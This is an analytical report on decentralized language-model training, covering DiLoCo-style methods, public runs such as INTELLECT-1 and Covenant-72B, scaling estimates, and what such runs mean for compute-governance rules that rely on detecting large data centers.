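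| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute cost of 8 replicas relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90M | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 1.95 times |
| 335M | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 | 1.61 times |
| 1.3B | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.42 times |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.35 times |
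| 4B | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | Not tested | |
| 10B | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not tested | |

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, but it did slightly better than ordinary training, apparently because of the additional momentum in the outer step. A data center could also train this way, so DiLoCo with one replica is the best baseline for measuring how much spreading the work hurts performance.

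The last column converts the difference in loss into compute. Charles and colleagues found that the loss with one replica falls in proportion to N^−0.0961, where N is the number of parameters. At 2.4B, the loss with eight replicas was 2.351 ÷ 2.317, or 1.0147 times as high. The equivalent difference in model size is

1.0147^(1/0.0961) ≈ 1.16.

The number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a model 1.16 times as large needs about 1.35 times (1.16²) the compute. Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from one node to eight requires 1.5 times the compute, which is in the middle of this range.

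The extra loss compared with data parallelism shrinks as models grow, which favors large runs, but it is unclear how far this continues. With four replicas, the loss was 0.26% higher at 2.4B parameters, 0.27% at 4B and 0.29% at 10B. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4B model, which doesn't match the losses it reports.) Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from the smaller ones instead of tuning them, so differences this small may not mean much.

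The study also tested conditions closer to those of the public runs. With up to four replicas, the comparison between DiLoCo and data parallelism stayed essentially the same when models trained on up to 16 times the usual number of tokens. INTELLECT-1 used five times the usual number. Synchronizing less often raised the loss, but by less in larger models. DiLoCo also tolerated large batches much better than data parallelism, which helps when many nodes train at once because the amount of text per step grows with the number of nodes.

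INTELLECT-1 averaged about ten nodes and synchronized less often than the models in the study, so a reasonable guess is that DiLoCo required 1.5 times as much compute as centralized training would have. Its 6 × 10²² FLOP would then be equivalent to 4 × 10²² FLOP of centralized training, about what LLaMA-7B used. This could explain why INTELLECT-1 scored closer to LLaMA-7B than to LLaMA-13B on MMLU, but not why it scored six points below LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, which again suggests that the data was responsible.

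### SparseLoCo and methods that don't wait

Charles and colleagues tested up to eight replicas, fewer than the 14 nodes of INTELLECT-1 or the 20 of Covenant-72B. The SparseLoCo experiments go up to 32 replicas. The table gives the final loss of 512M models. Each SparseLoCo result uses the share of values to send that worked best in that setting. AdamW, which synchronizes at every step, reached a loss of 2.69.

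| Steps between synchronizations | Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

SparseLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo in every case while sending far less data, but only when the share of values it sent was well chosen. Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of values every 30 steps. At that share and with 16 replicas, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.76 with 15 steps between synchronizations, about the same as DiLoCo's, and 2.92 with 50 steps, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87. These small experiments show a large saving in communication, but they don't clearly show that Covenant-72B's settings gave better quality than DiLoCo would have.

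The gap with AdamW is large at 512M, but it shrinks with model size here too. A 2B model with 16 replicas and 50 steps between synchronizations reached a loss of 2.36 with SparseLoCo, 2.37 with DiLoCo and 2.34 with AdamW. Judging by how much AdamW improved between the two sizes, SparseLoCo's disadvantage at 2B was equivalent to training with about 1.2 times less compute. The small runs were also very short. At 50 steps per round, the 512M models synchronized only 49 times, whereas Covenant-72B went through 6,190 rounds and had much more time to correct errors.

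The 2B results also illustrate how poorly benchmarks measure differences this small. DiLoCo had the highest loss of the three methods but the best score on ARC-Easy, 60.5 compared with AdamW's 58.4.

A further test used a mixture-of-experts model. SparseLoCo reached 2.741, practically the same as AdamW's 2.739, while DiLoCo reached 2.803. SparseLoCo's result is encouraging because several large models, including DeepSeek-V3, use this design, but the test model had only 645 million parameters.

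Methods that let nodes continue training during an exchange can cost more. *LACCO* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, compares several of them on a 134M model that synchronizes every 30 steps:

| Replicas | DiLoCo, which waits | LACCO | Delayed DiLoCo | Eager DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 | 2.953 | 3.027 | 2.946 |
| 4 | 2.961 | 2.988 | 3.117 | 3.020 |
| 8 | 3.029 | 3.054 | 3.209 | 3.183 |
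| 16 | 3.143 | 3.154 | 3.353 | 3.445 |

In eager DiLoCo, a node begins the next round with its own newest update instead of waiting for the average. With two replicas, that update makes up half of the average, so the substitution does little harm. With 16, it makes up only a sixteenth, and the method performs much worse. LACCO gives all replicas the same update and stays within 1% of ordinary DiLoCo. High utilization can therefore reduce quality considerably, but doesn't have to. Ordinary DiLoCo also became 7% worse between 2 and 16 replicas, partly because the experiment kept the total batch size and all other settings fixed instead of retuning them.

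There is little evidence from larger controlled experiments. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates much bigger decentralized runs, but its estimates of lost quality are based on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas.

Centralized training is also improving. Nearly all of these comparisons use AdamW, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a shift toward Muon in large-scale pretraining. Muon reportedly reaches the same loss in about half as many steps. A decentralized run that matches AdamW could therefore need about twice as much compute as a central run using Muon. Researchers have combined Muon with DiLoCo, so this gap need not last, but the public pretraining runs did not use the two together.

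### How far the models are from current ones

The centrally trained models in the benchmark comparisons were already old when the decentralized runs ended. The first LLaMA models and LLaMA 2 date from 2023 and K2 from 2024, while the report on Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that INTELLECT-1 was behind the best models of its time, which had been trained on about ten times as many tokens.

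Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of general capability, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model released around the same time. The two used similar amounts of training compute, so by this measure decentralization did not waste much of it. However, INTELLECT-1 has 10B parameters, so it costs users more to run than the 1.5B model.

Covenant-72B's chat version does well in some areas against the models chosen for comparison. It scored 64.7 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 26.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while K2's chat version scored 45.5 and 19.1. It was well behind K2 on GSM8K (63.9 to 79.0) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 to 69.8). But none of these models had the long reinforcement learning that newer ones receive. QwQ-32B, the model INTELLECT-2 started from in early 2025, has less than half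 as many parameters as Covenant-72B and solved about three quarters of the problems on AIME, a competition harder than most of MATH.

Covenant-72B was also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, and fine-tuning extended this length to 8,192. The base model of Hermes 4.3, from 2025, can handle 512,000 tokens.

The quality lost to decentralization can explain only a small part of this gap. Making up for that loss would take 1.5 times the compute, whereas the upper limit Kaplan gave for most Claude models of 2026 is roughly 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The newer models also have better data and far more post-training.

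## Estimating whether the methods reach frontier scale

Decentralized training can reach the frontier only if its methods still work in runs about a thousand times larger than today's and developers can gather enough chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the methods would probably work, but that decentralized developers were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

### Epoch AI's scaling argument

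The argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10B model with 6 × 10²² FLOP and sent each number in 8 bits. Sending 4 bits would halve the messages. Sending only a quarter of the values, as SparseLoCo's sparsification allows, would make them four times smaller again. The same links could then carry the updates of a model eight times as large. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, as the common Chinchilla rule recommends, that means

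8² = 64 times the compute.

Overlapping communication with training adds a further gain. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes and then, by Epoch AI's figure, exchanged data for 7. With the exchange in the background, the model could grow until the exchange took as long as the computing. But a larger model would also get a larger cluster, which would finish each round sooner. Epoch AI estimates that for a model n times as large, the computing time per round shrinks by a factor of n^0.7 while the exchange takes n times as long. The limit is therefore where

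38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n,

which gives n ≈ 2.7. Epoch AI rounds this down to 2, or four times the compute. Together, the two steps would allow a 160B model trained on 16 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's compute.

This is too generous, partly because a sparse message also has to identify which values it contains. A simple way to do that is to include a map with one bit per parameter. Sending a quarter of the values at 4 bits each adds an average of one more bit per parameter, so the messages shrink from 8 bits per parameter to 2, a factor of 4 instead of 8.

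Epoch AI also allows for shorter rounds only in the overlap step, although the larger cluster would shorten them in the compression step too. If the messages are c times smaller, the limit for both steps together is

38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n ÷ c.

With c = 8, the model could be about 9 times as large and use 84 times the compute. With c = 4, it could be about 6 times as large and use 37 times the compute, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about two thirds of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a seventh of what Epoch AI's two steps imply. A developer could go further by training for longer on a smaller cluster or by synchronizing less often.

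### What Covenant-72B confirms

Covenant-72B is the best available test of the compression step. Its model was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1's, close to the predicted factor of eight, and its nodes spent less of each round waiting. Each node sent 1/37 as much data per parameter as in INTELLECT-1, so Epoch AI underestimated how far a developer could compress uploads.

The run is much weaker evidence about compute. It used only 8 times as much as INTELLECT-1 because the amount of text hardly changed. Using 64 times as much would have taken about two years with the same 17 or so contributors, or about 135 contributors in the same time. With 135, each would have had to download about 266 GB of the others' updates per round, which takes nearly nine minutes even at 4 Gb/s. A server that merged the updates first could limit the download to 36 GB (the full update at 4 bits per value), but every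 contributor would have to trust that server.

Covenant-72B didn't test the overlap step, since its nodes stopped computing for 70 seconds per round to communicate. By Epoch AI's formula, communicating during the 20 minutes of computing instead would allow a model about five times as large, or nearly 400B parameters. Such a model would not have fit on the contributors' servers, which the 72B model already nearly filled, so by then memory limited the model's size more than bandwidth did.

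### Google DeepMind's results from 2026

The strongest new evidence on overlap comes from a large company's paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Its method divides the model's weights into 24 fragments. At every step, each site (a "learner") sends one fragment to a central program and receives the merged version two steps later, while training continues. The central program waits briefly for slower learners, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text. A failed learner can catch up later without stopping the rest.

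A 9B model trained with eight learners averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for ordinary data parallelism, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, compared with 56.2. A 2B model was slightly worse than its data-parallel counterpart after 26 billion tokens but slightly better after 1.3 trillion. This is encouraging because frontier models train on far more than 1.3 trillion tokens.

Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12B model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. According to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, this was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. The test is still good evidence that exchanging data need not hold up the computing, because Douillard, Rush and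 colleagues found that the exchange reliably fitted within a single training step.

The same paper found a limit to compression. Sending 4 bits per value raised the loss by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B's nodes sent 2 bits per value, but they stored the rounding errors and added them to later messages. The Google paper describes no such correction.

For larger models, only simulations are available. Charles and colleagues calculated that a 405B model synchronizing every 100 steps would need 2 Gb/s between sites to keep its chips computing half the time, compared with 126.5 Gb/s for data parallelism. The calculation assumes no low-bit compression and no overlap between communication and computation, so a real run could need less. A link this fast is realistic between data centers, but very few homes have one.

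### From 8 nodes to 10,000

Adding nodes lowers quality even when bandwidth is sufficient. Epoch AI takes the cost of going from one node to eight as 1.5 times the compute, and says that "naively" 10,000 nodes would need 6 times as much. It doesn't print the derivation, but the figure follows if every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the cost by 1.5 again. For R nodes,

cost = R^(log 1.5 ÷ log 8) = R^0.195,

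and 10,000^0.195 ≈ 6.

Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their model sizes and node counts together, in which N is the number of parameters:

loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × R^0.0116.

Going from 1 node to 10,000 would raise this loss by 11%. Making up for that would take a model three times as large, and so about 9 times the compute. The same experiments therefore support an estimate of 6 or 9 times the compute, depending on how one extrapolates from them, and neither estimate is based on data from more than eight nodes.

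Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, have since tested up to 128 workers, each training its own copy of the model. Their results suggest that the compute penalty rises faster than the power law predicts. The table converts their losses into compute relative to one DiLoCo worker, which is set to 1, using the same relation between loss and model size as the eight-replica estimate.

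| Parameters | Workers | Power law | DiLoCo, measured | IsoLoCo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512M | 8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 512M | 16 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 512M | 32 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 512M | 64 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 178M | 128 | 2.6 | 26 | 7.5 |

The penalty for using DiLoCo with 64 workers is already as large as Epoch AI expects for 10,000. But the models in these experiments are tiny, and the total amount of text per step was fixed, so with 128 workers, each one processed just two passages of 2,048 tokens per step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes part of the penalty to these small batches, because each worker's optimizer has to estimate running averages of the gradient from very little data. If so, better optimizer settings could reduce the penalty.

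A real network could give each node more text, but only up to a point. If 10,000 nodes each processed as much per step as a Covenant-72B contributor, one step would use 3.9 billion tokens. A 15-trillion-token run would end after about 3,800 steps, or 127 synchronizations at Covenant-72B's interval, compared with 6,190 for Covenant-72B itself. According to the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch for 10,000 nodes is only about 23 times as large as for one.

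IsoLoCo, the better method in the table, changes how the nodes combine their updates. It splits the averaged update for each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few strong directions can't dominate. Horoi and colleagues found that nearly all of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried the same correction in their own system and found that plain averaging did better.

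Updates from different learners are almost perpendicular to each other, so their average is much shorter than the individual updates. With 16 learners, it is only about a quarter as long as a single update, and with 10,000 it would be a hundredth as long. The paper's fix is to average lengths and directions separately. In a 2B model with 16 learners, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5, about the same as with eight learners, though the image scores remained lower.

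Infrequent synchronization may harm larger models less, as it did in the experiments by Charles and colleagues. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite for very long intervals. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps made little difference at 160M parameters but gave noticeably worse results at 600M and 1.5B. The 160M model was trained on different text from the 600M one, so size may not be the only reason.

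The estimate of six times the compute is therefore a guess that could be far off in either direction. It could be too high for a large model with better averaging, and it is probably too low for plain DiLoCo.

### Models too large for one node

With AdamW and 32-bit numbers, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB before it processes any text. That would fill eleven of the eight-GPU servers that Covenant-72B's contributors used. The servers would need fast links between them, so each node would be a small data center, and far fewer people could contribute one.

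Pluralis addresses this by splitting the model across machines. Long (2024) points out in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits. With its gradients and optimizer data, it would take roughly 16 GB, which still fits on a good gaming card. Epoch AI adds that splitting becomes more efficient as models grow. Doubling a layer's width doubles the size of its activations but quadruples the arithmetic, so the machines spend relatively less time sending data.

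Long's forecast has held up fairly well so far. The best example in 2024 was a 1.3B model that trained at about half speed over 200 Mb/s connections. Pluralis-8B, more than six times as large, reached 63% of a centralized run's efficiency. But at 16 GB per machine, a single copy of a trillion-parameter model would need a chain of about 1,000 machines, compared with seven stages for Pluralis-8B, and every passage of text would have to go through the whole chain in both directions.

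### Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run provides the best argument that bandwidth will matter less in future. Machines that only generated rollouts did about 80% of the computing, and generating text takes more machine time than the number of arithmetic operations suggests. If developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a larger share of the work will suit geographically scattered machines.

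Each worker still has to download the whole model, which is 1 TB for a trillion parameters at one byte per weight. At the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts, each new version would take almost four hours to arrive, compared with 14 minutes for the 32B model. A trusted cluster also has to update the weights, and someone has to pretrain the model first. Reinforcement learning could let outsiders contribute much of a frontier model's post-training, but they would still depend on whoever owns the base model.

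Mixture-of-experts models have a more mixed effect. They need less arithmetic per token, and developers can place different experts on different machines. In Google's tests with eight learners, models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters were about as good as those trained with data parallelism.

A mixture-of-experts design makes the bandwidth problem worse for data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, but each node would have to store and synchronize all 671 billion. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needs 4.3 Gb/s to keep its chips computing half the time, more than twice as much as a dense 405B model. Spreading the experts over different machines would reduce how much each has to store, but nobody has done this in a public run of frontier size.

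### A worked example

Combining the separate losses gives a rough estimate of how much more compute a decentralized run would need than a centralized one of the same quality. The table covers eight large sites under trusted owners, 10,000 servers that each hold the whole model, and 10,000 smaller machines in 200 groups of 50, with each group holding one copy of the model.

| Loss | Eight large sites | 10,000 servers | 200 groups of 50 machines |
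|---|---|---|---|
| Quality lost by adding copies | 1.35 (measured at 2.4B) | 6 (extrapolated from 8 copies) | 2.8 (extrapolated from 8 copies) |
| Sending 4-bit values | 1.02 (measured at 2B) | 1.02 (measured at 2B) | 1.02 (measured at 2B) |
| Waiting, departures and mixed hardware | 1.05 (assumed) | 1.06 (measured with 20 nodes, waiting only) | 1.59 (measured in Pluralis-8B) |
| Updates the run doesn't use | 1 (assumed) | 1.44 (measured in Covenant-72B) | 1.44 (measured in Covenant-72B) |
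| Compute relative to a centralized run | 1.4 | 9 | 6.5 |

The eight sites lose little, and would lose even less than the table suggests if Google's benchmark results hold at larger sizes. The small loss also explains why companies can consider linking gigawatt data centers over dedicated fiber.

Grouping the small machines makes each copy of the model slower to train but leaves 200 copies to merge instead of 10,000, which more than compensates. Grouping also solves the memory problem for models of moderate size. So if thousands of outsiders ever train a very large model together, Pluralis's approach of splitting the model looks more promising than giving everyone a full copy.

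These totals assume that the losses multiply, but they might not. For example, compression could do more harm when there are more copies. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers haven't tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination. No public run has combined a split model, heavily compressed updates and thousands of untrusted machines.

INTELLECT-1's sponsors paid roughly $20 an hour for eight H100s. At that price and 40% MFU, a centralized run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $175 million. The same run would cost about $250 million on the eight sites, $1.1 billion on the 200 groups and $1.6 billion on the 10,000 servers. Using idle machines would offset the extra cost only if they were very cheap.

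### Growth rates and the catch-up date

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier training grew 5-fold per year. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of 4 each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a compute gap of about 2,000-fold. The date depends heavily on the growth rates. Epoch AI's website gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold for frontier growth. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still about 1,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

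| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Catch-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | Early 2030 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | End of 2030 |
| 20-fold | 6-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | End of 2035 |
| None in 2026, then 20-fold | 5-fold | Early 2033 |

The last row is closest to what has happened since. Twenty-fold growth from Covenant-72B would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest new pretraining run covered here, Pluralis-8B, used less than 1/300 of that. One year of data isn't enough to disprove a trend made up of a few irregular jumps, but extending it to 2030 now looks optimistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth in frontier training compute at 5-fold per year.

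The trends also conflict with the supply of chips. According to the same page, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold per year. If the total stock grows at that rate, a network growing 20-fold per year must increase its share of the world's chips eightfold every year. Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 360 H100s at a time, out of roughly 15.7 million worldwide. After five years of such growth, a decentralized run would need about 75% of all AI chips. The largest data center of late 2025 had 2% of them, and with 5-fold growth per year it would need another 61%. Longer runs and better software could provide part of the growth, but the two trends can't both continue for five years just by adding chips.

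For some purposes, a fixed amount of compute may also be a better comparison than a moving frontier. If 20-fold growth resumed, decentralized runs would reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's upper limit for most Claude models of 2026, in less than two years, though the leading companies would probably be using more compute by then.

### How many chips a network could gather

Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how large a decentralized network could become. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 100 days at that speed would give

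2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about as much as GPT-4. This is an upper limit for volunteers. The peak was temporary, and Long puts it at only half as much. Folding@home's tasks were also independent of each other, whereas training would lose most of the chips' theoretical speed to memory, waiting and merging. Chips have improved so much that about 2,500 H100s would now match Folding@home's peak on paper.

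Payment can attract large investments in decentralized computing. Bitcoin miners, who compete to solve numerical puzzles for newly issued coins, own equipment worth about $30 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The same money would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison is only about money, since mining machines would be useless for training.

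Long makes a bolder comparison with the electricity used by Bitcoin mining, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, or about 70 times what the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy in 2024 would draw. But Epoch AI's figures imply that hardware costs about $2 million per megawatt for mining and $30 million for AI, so the same investment would buy only a fifteenth as many megawatts of AI chips.

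From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last three to six years. These two estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth per year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. On Epoch AI's own assumptions, networks would reach their maximum size well before the end of the five years they need to catch up.

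Idle chips could add to this. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power, though their share may rise considerably within a few years. But many of the other chips already serve paying customers, so they aren't idle.

### Whether tokens could pay for it

Long argues that the cost of training hardly matters if a network can produce the best model, because users will switch to it and its revenue will cover an inefficient training run. Low utilization is also acceptable on machines that would otherwise sit idle, and scattered machines can use cheap local electricity and avoid a data center's cooling costs. While the network is still small, it can earn money from specialized models. Nous Research makes a similar argument for using idle hardware.

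This works only if a network becomes larger than any company's data centers, and Bitcoin is a weak precedent for that. A mining machine has no other use, so its owner has little to lose by staying when the coin's price falls, but the owner of eight B200s can rent them to someone else the same day. Checking a training update takes computing and some judgment, whereas anyone can check a miner's answer almost instantly. Each additional copy of a model also makes merging harder, while an additional miner does not make the other miners' work less useful.

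Covenant-72B, the main test of token payments at scale, had fewer contributors than planned, and the token later lost value in the dispute with Bittensor. Token buyers would have to pay something like a billion dollars to fund a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, for a model that doesn't exist yet, and the network can't easily charge for using the model if it releases the weights.

Sceptics can also point out that better methods help large companies too. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo with four learners and added up to twelve more whenever spare chips would be available. With the same total compute, a 2B model finished training in 62% of the original time with little change in quality, compared with 80% for data parallelism. Google owns and controls the machines, so it doesn't need to issue tokens, check for cheating or admit outside participants.

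## What the runs mean for rules that depend on finding large data centers

Many proposals to regulate or limit frontier training assume the training needs a few large sites, which governments can see and count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons regulators focus on computing power. Computing power is detectable because big runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Decentralized training mainly threatens detectability.

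A 2024 US proposal relied on this assumption. The Department of Commerce wanted owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2024). Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, networked at 300 Gbit/s or faster. Developers would also have had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025, a new executive order revoked the one on which the proposal was based.

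A limit on a run's total compute still applies when the developer splits the run across many sites, although the total becomes harder to check. A limit on the size of a site can fail to cover such a run at all. INTELLECT-1's nodes, for example, had eight H100s each, and the links between them reached 4 Gb/s at most.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of total compute poses a systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

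The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed the strictest limits. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

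| Rule | Limit on a run | Covenant-72B's compute relative to the limit | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | Report above 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.5% | About 100,000 H100s or more |
| EU AI Act | Extra obligations above 10²⁵ FLOP | 5% | No site limit |
| MIRI draft, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 48% | More than 16 H100s |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10²² FLOP | 48 times the limit | More than 16 H100s |

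The public runs are far too small for the American and European limits to affect them. Under MIRI's draft, all the main pretraining runs would have needed approval, and Consilience at its planned length would have been illegal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that monitored runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, a requirement that a volunteer network like Pluralis-8B's, with 330 nodes, could hardly have met.

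### The argument against site-based rules

The argument that decentralized training defeats such rules has four premises:

1. A developer can train a frontier model on many small sites.
2. Authorities can't reliably find sites that small.
3. The developer can get enough chips without the authorities noticing.
4. Somebody with the necessary money has a reason to do this.

The public runs partly support the technical premise. They show that pretraining works over ordinary internet links, but the largest used at least 200 times less compute than frontier runs, and nobody has measured how much quality is lost with thousands of nodes.

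*Article V* of a closely related draft treaty, published on If Anyone Builds It, a book's companion website, describes data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It considers the difficulty unclear at 1,000 chips and says that finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. The nodes of the public runs are at the difficult end of this scale; a Covenant-72B server, for example, is equivalent to about 18 H100s.

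The runs are no evidence of how well authorities could find machines whose owners didn't want them found, because nobody had to search for these nodes. The developers advertised their runs and showed some of them on live dashboards. INTELLECT-1's contributors rented machines through Prime Intellect's platform, so the company knew where its nodes were.

The runs also provide little evidence about acquiring chips, since Covenant-72B used the equivalent of only about 360 H100s at a time. Smuggling provides more. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Governments can evidently lose track of enough chips for a frontier run. But the estimate exists because people noticed chips going missing, even if they couldn't locate each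 one.

As for motive, the public developers wanted attention, which brought them contributors and investors. The leading AI companies can build their own data centers and have little to gain from using thousands of small sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as less of a concern than another actor that wants to hide the scale of a run. For a ban like MIRI's, the most serious candidate for such an actor is a state that signs the agreement and secretly breaks it.

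### One owner with many sites

A state would not need volunteers for a decentralized training run, so the distinction Kryś and colleagues draw between one owner with several sites and a community network matters for regulation. A regulator can hold a single owner responsible but may not see all its sites. A volunteer network is likely to be visible because it has to recruit, but it may have nobody in charge.

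*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a single owner who splits 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. If this raised the cost of training by 30%, a state that wanted to violate an agreement could easily afford it. The 30% is illustrative, but close to the 40% estimated above for eight large sites. Each of the 20 sites would still be nearly 300 times the size of a Covenant-72B server, but it is unclear whether authorities could find sites of that size.

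Some of the overhead in the public runs wouldn't apply to such an owner, who doesn't have to check contributors for cheating, pay them in tokens or wait for enough of them to turn up. Covenant-72B left 31% of the submitted updates unused. Without that loss, the estimate for 10,000 servers falls from 9 times the compute of a centralized run to about 6.5 times. An owner who bought identical hardware could also avoid part of Pluralis-8B's efficiency loss.

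These runs were public, so they provide no evidence about how hard it would be to keep a training run secret. It could be hard. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a secret frontier run on small unregistered clusters would need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians setting up and maintaining each one. The owner could never be sure that none of the technicians would report it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a run on tens of thousands of nodes could stay secret, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for a run on 20 larger sites with a small, loyal staff.

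Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in early 2025 or before, treats dispersed data centers as a smaller problem. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even when all their data centers are added together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and could share those records to identify a customer who splits a training run among several of them.

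Transformer also argued that linking the sites would require huge amounts of fiber-optic cable, and that the construction would be easy to notice. That argument is weaker now that Google's 12B test across four American regions has needed links of only 2 to 5 Gb/s. A frontier model would need more bandwidth, but perhaps not enough to require conspicuous new cables. The argument about ownership has held up better, because reducing communication doesn't reduce the number of chips a run needs.

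Transformer made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and might make large facilities less necessary. INTELLECT-2 partly supports this. An inspector who looked only at its training cluster would have seen about a fifth of the computing, although the run could not have happened without that cluster.

### Whether anyone could stop a run

Kryś and colleagues also worry about "shutdownability", the ability to stop a dangerous model during training or use. In a true peer-to-peer network, participants coordinate among themselves, so there would be nobody a government could order to shut the model down.

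Some developers see this as an advantage. Nous Research put Psyche's schedule on a blockchain partly so that no single party could control it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) observes that governments can use computing power to influence AI development because it is scarce and easy to detect, and says that a decentralized training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". The protocol is meant to let networks of smaller actors train capable models. That doesn't necessarily mean escaping regulation, but decentralization would help with both.

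All of the public runs relied on some central service, gatekeeper or validator, and each had a named company behind it that a court could have ordered to stop.

Stopping people from using a finished model is harder, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model for many users still takes specialized hardware, usually in large clusters, which gives governments another opportunity to intervene. Decentralized networks for running models could eventually remove that opportunity too.

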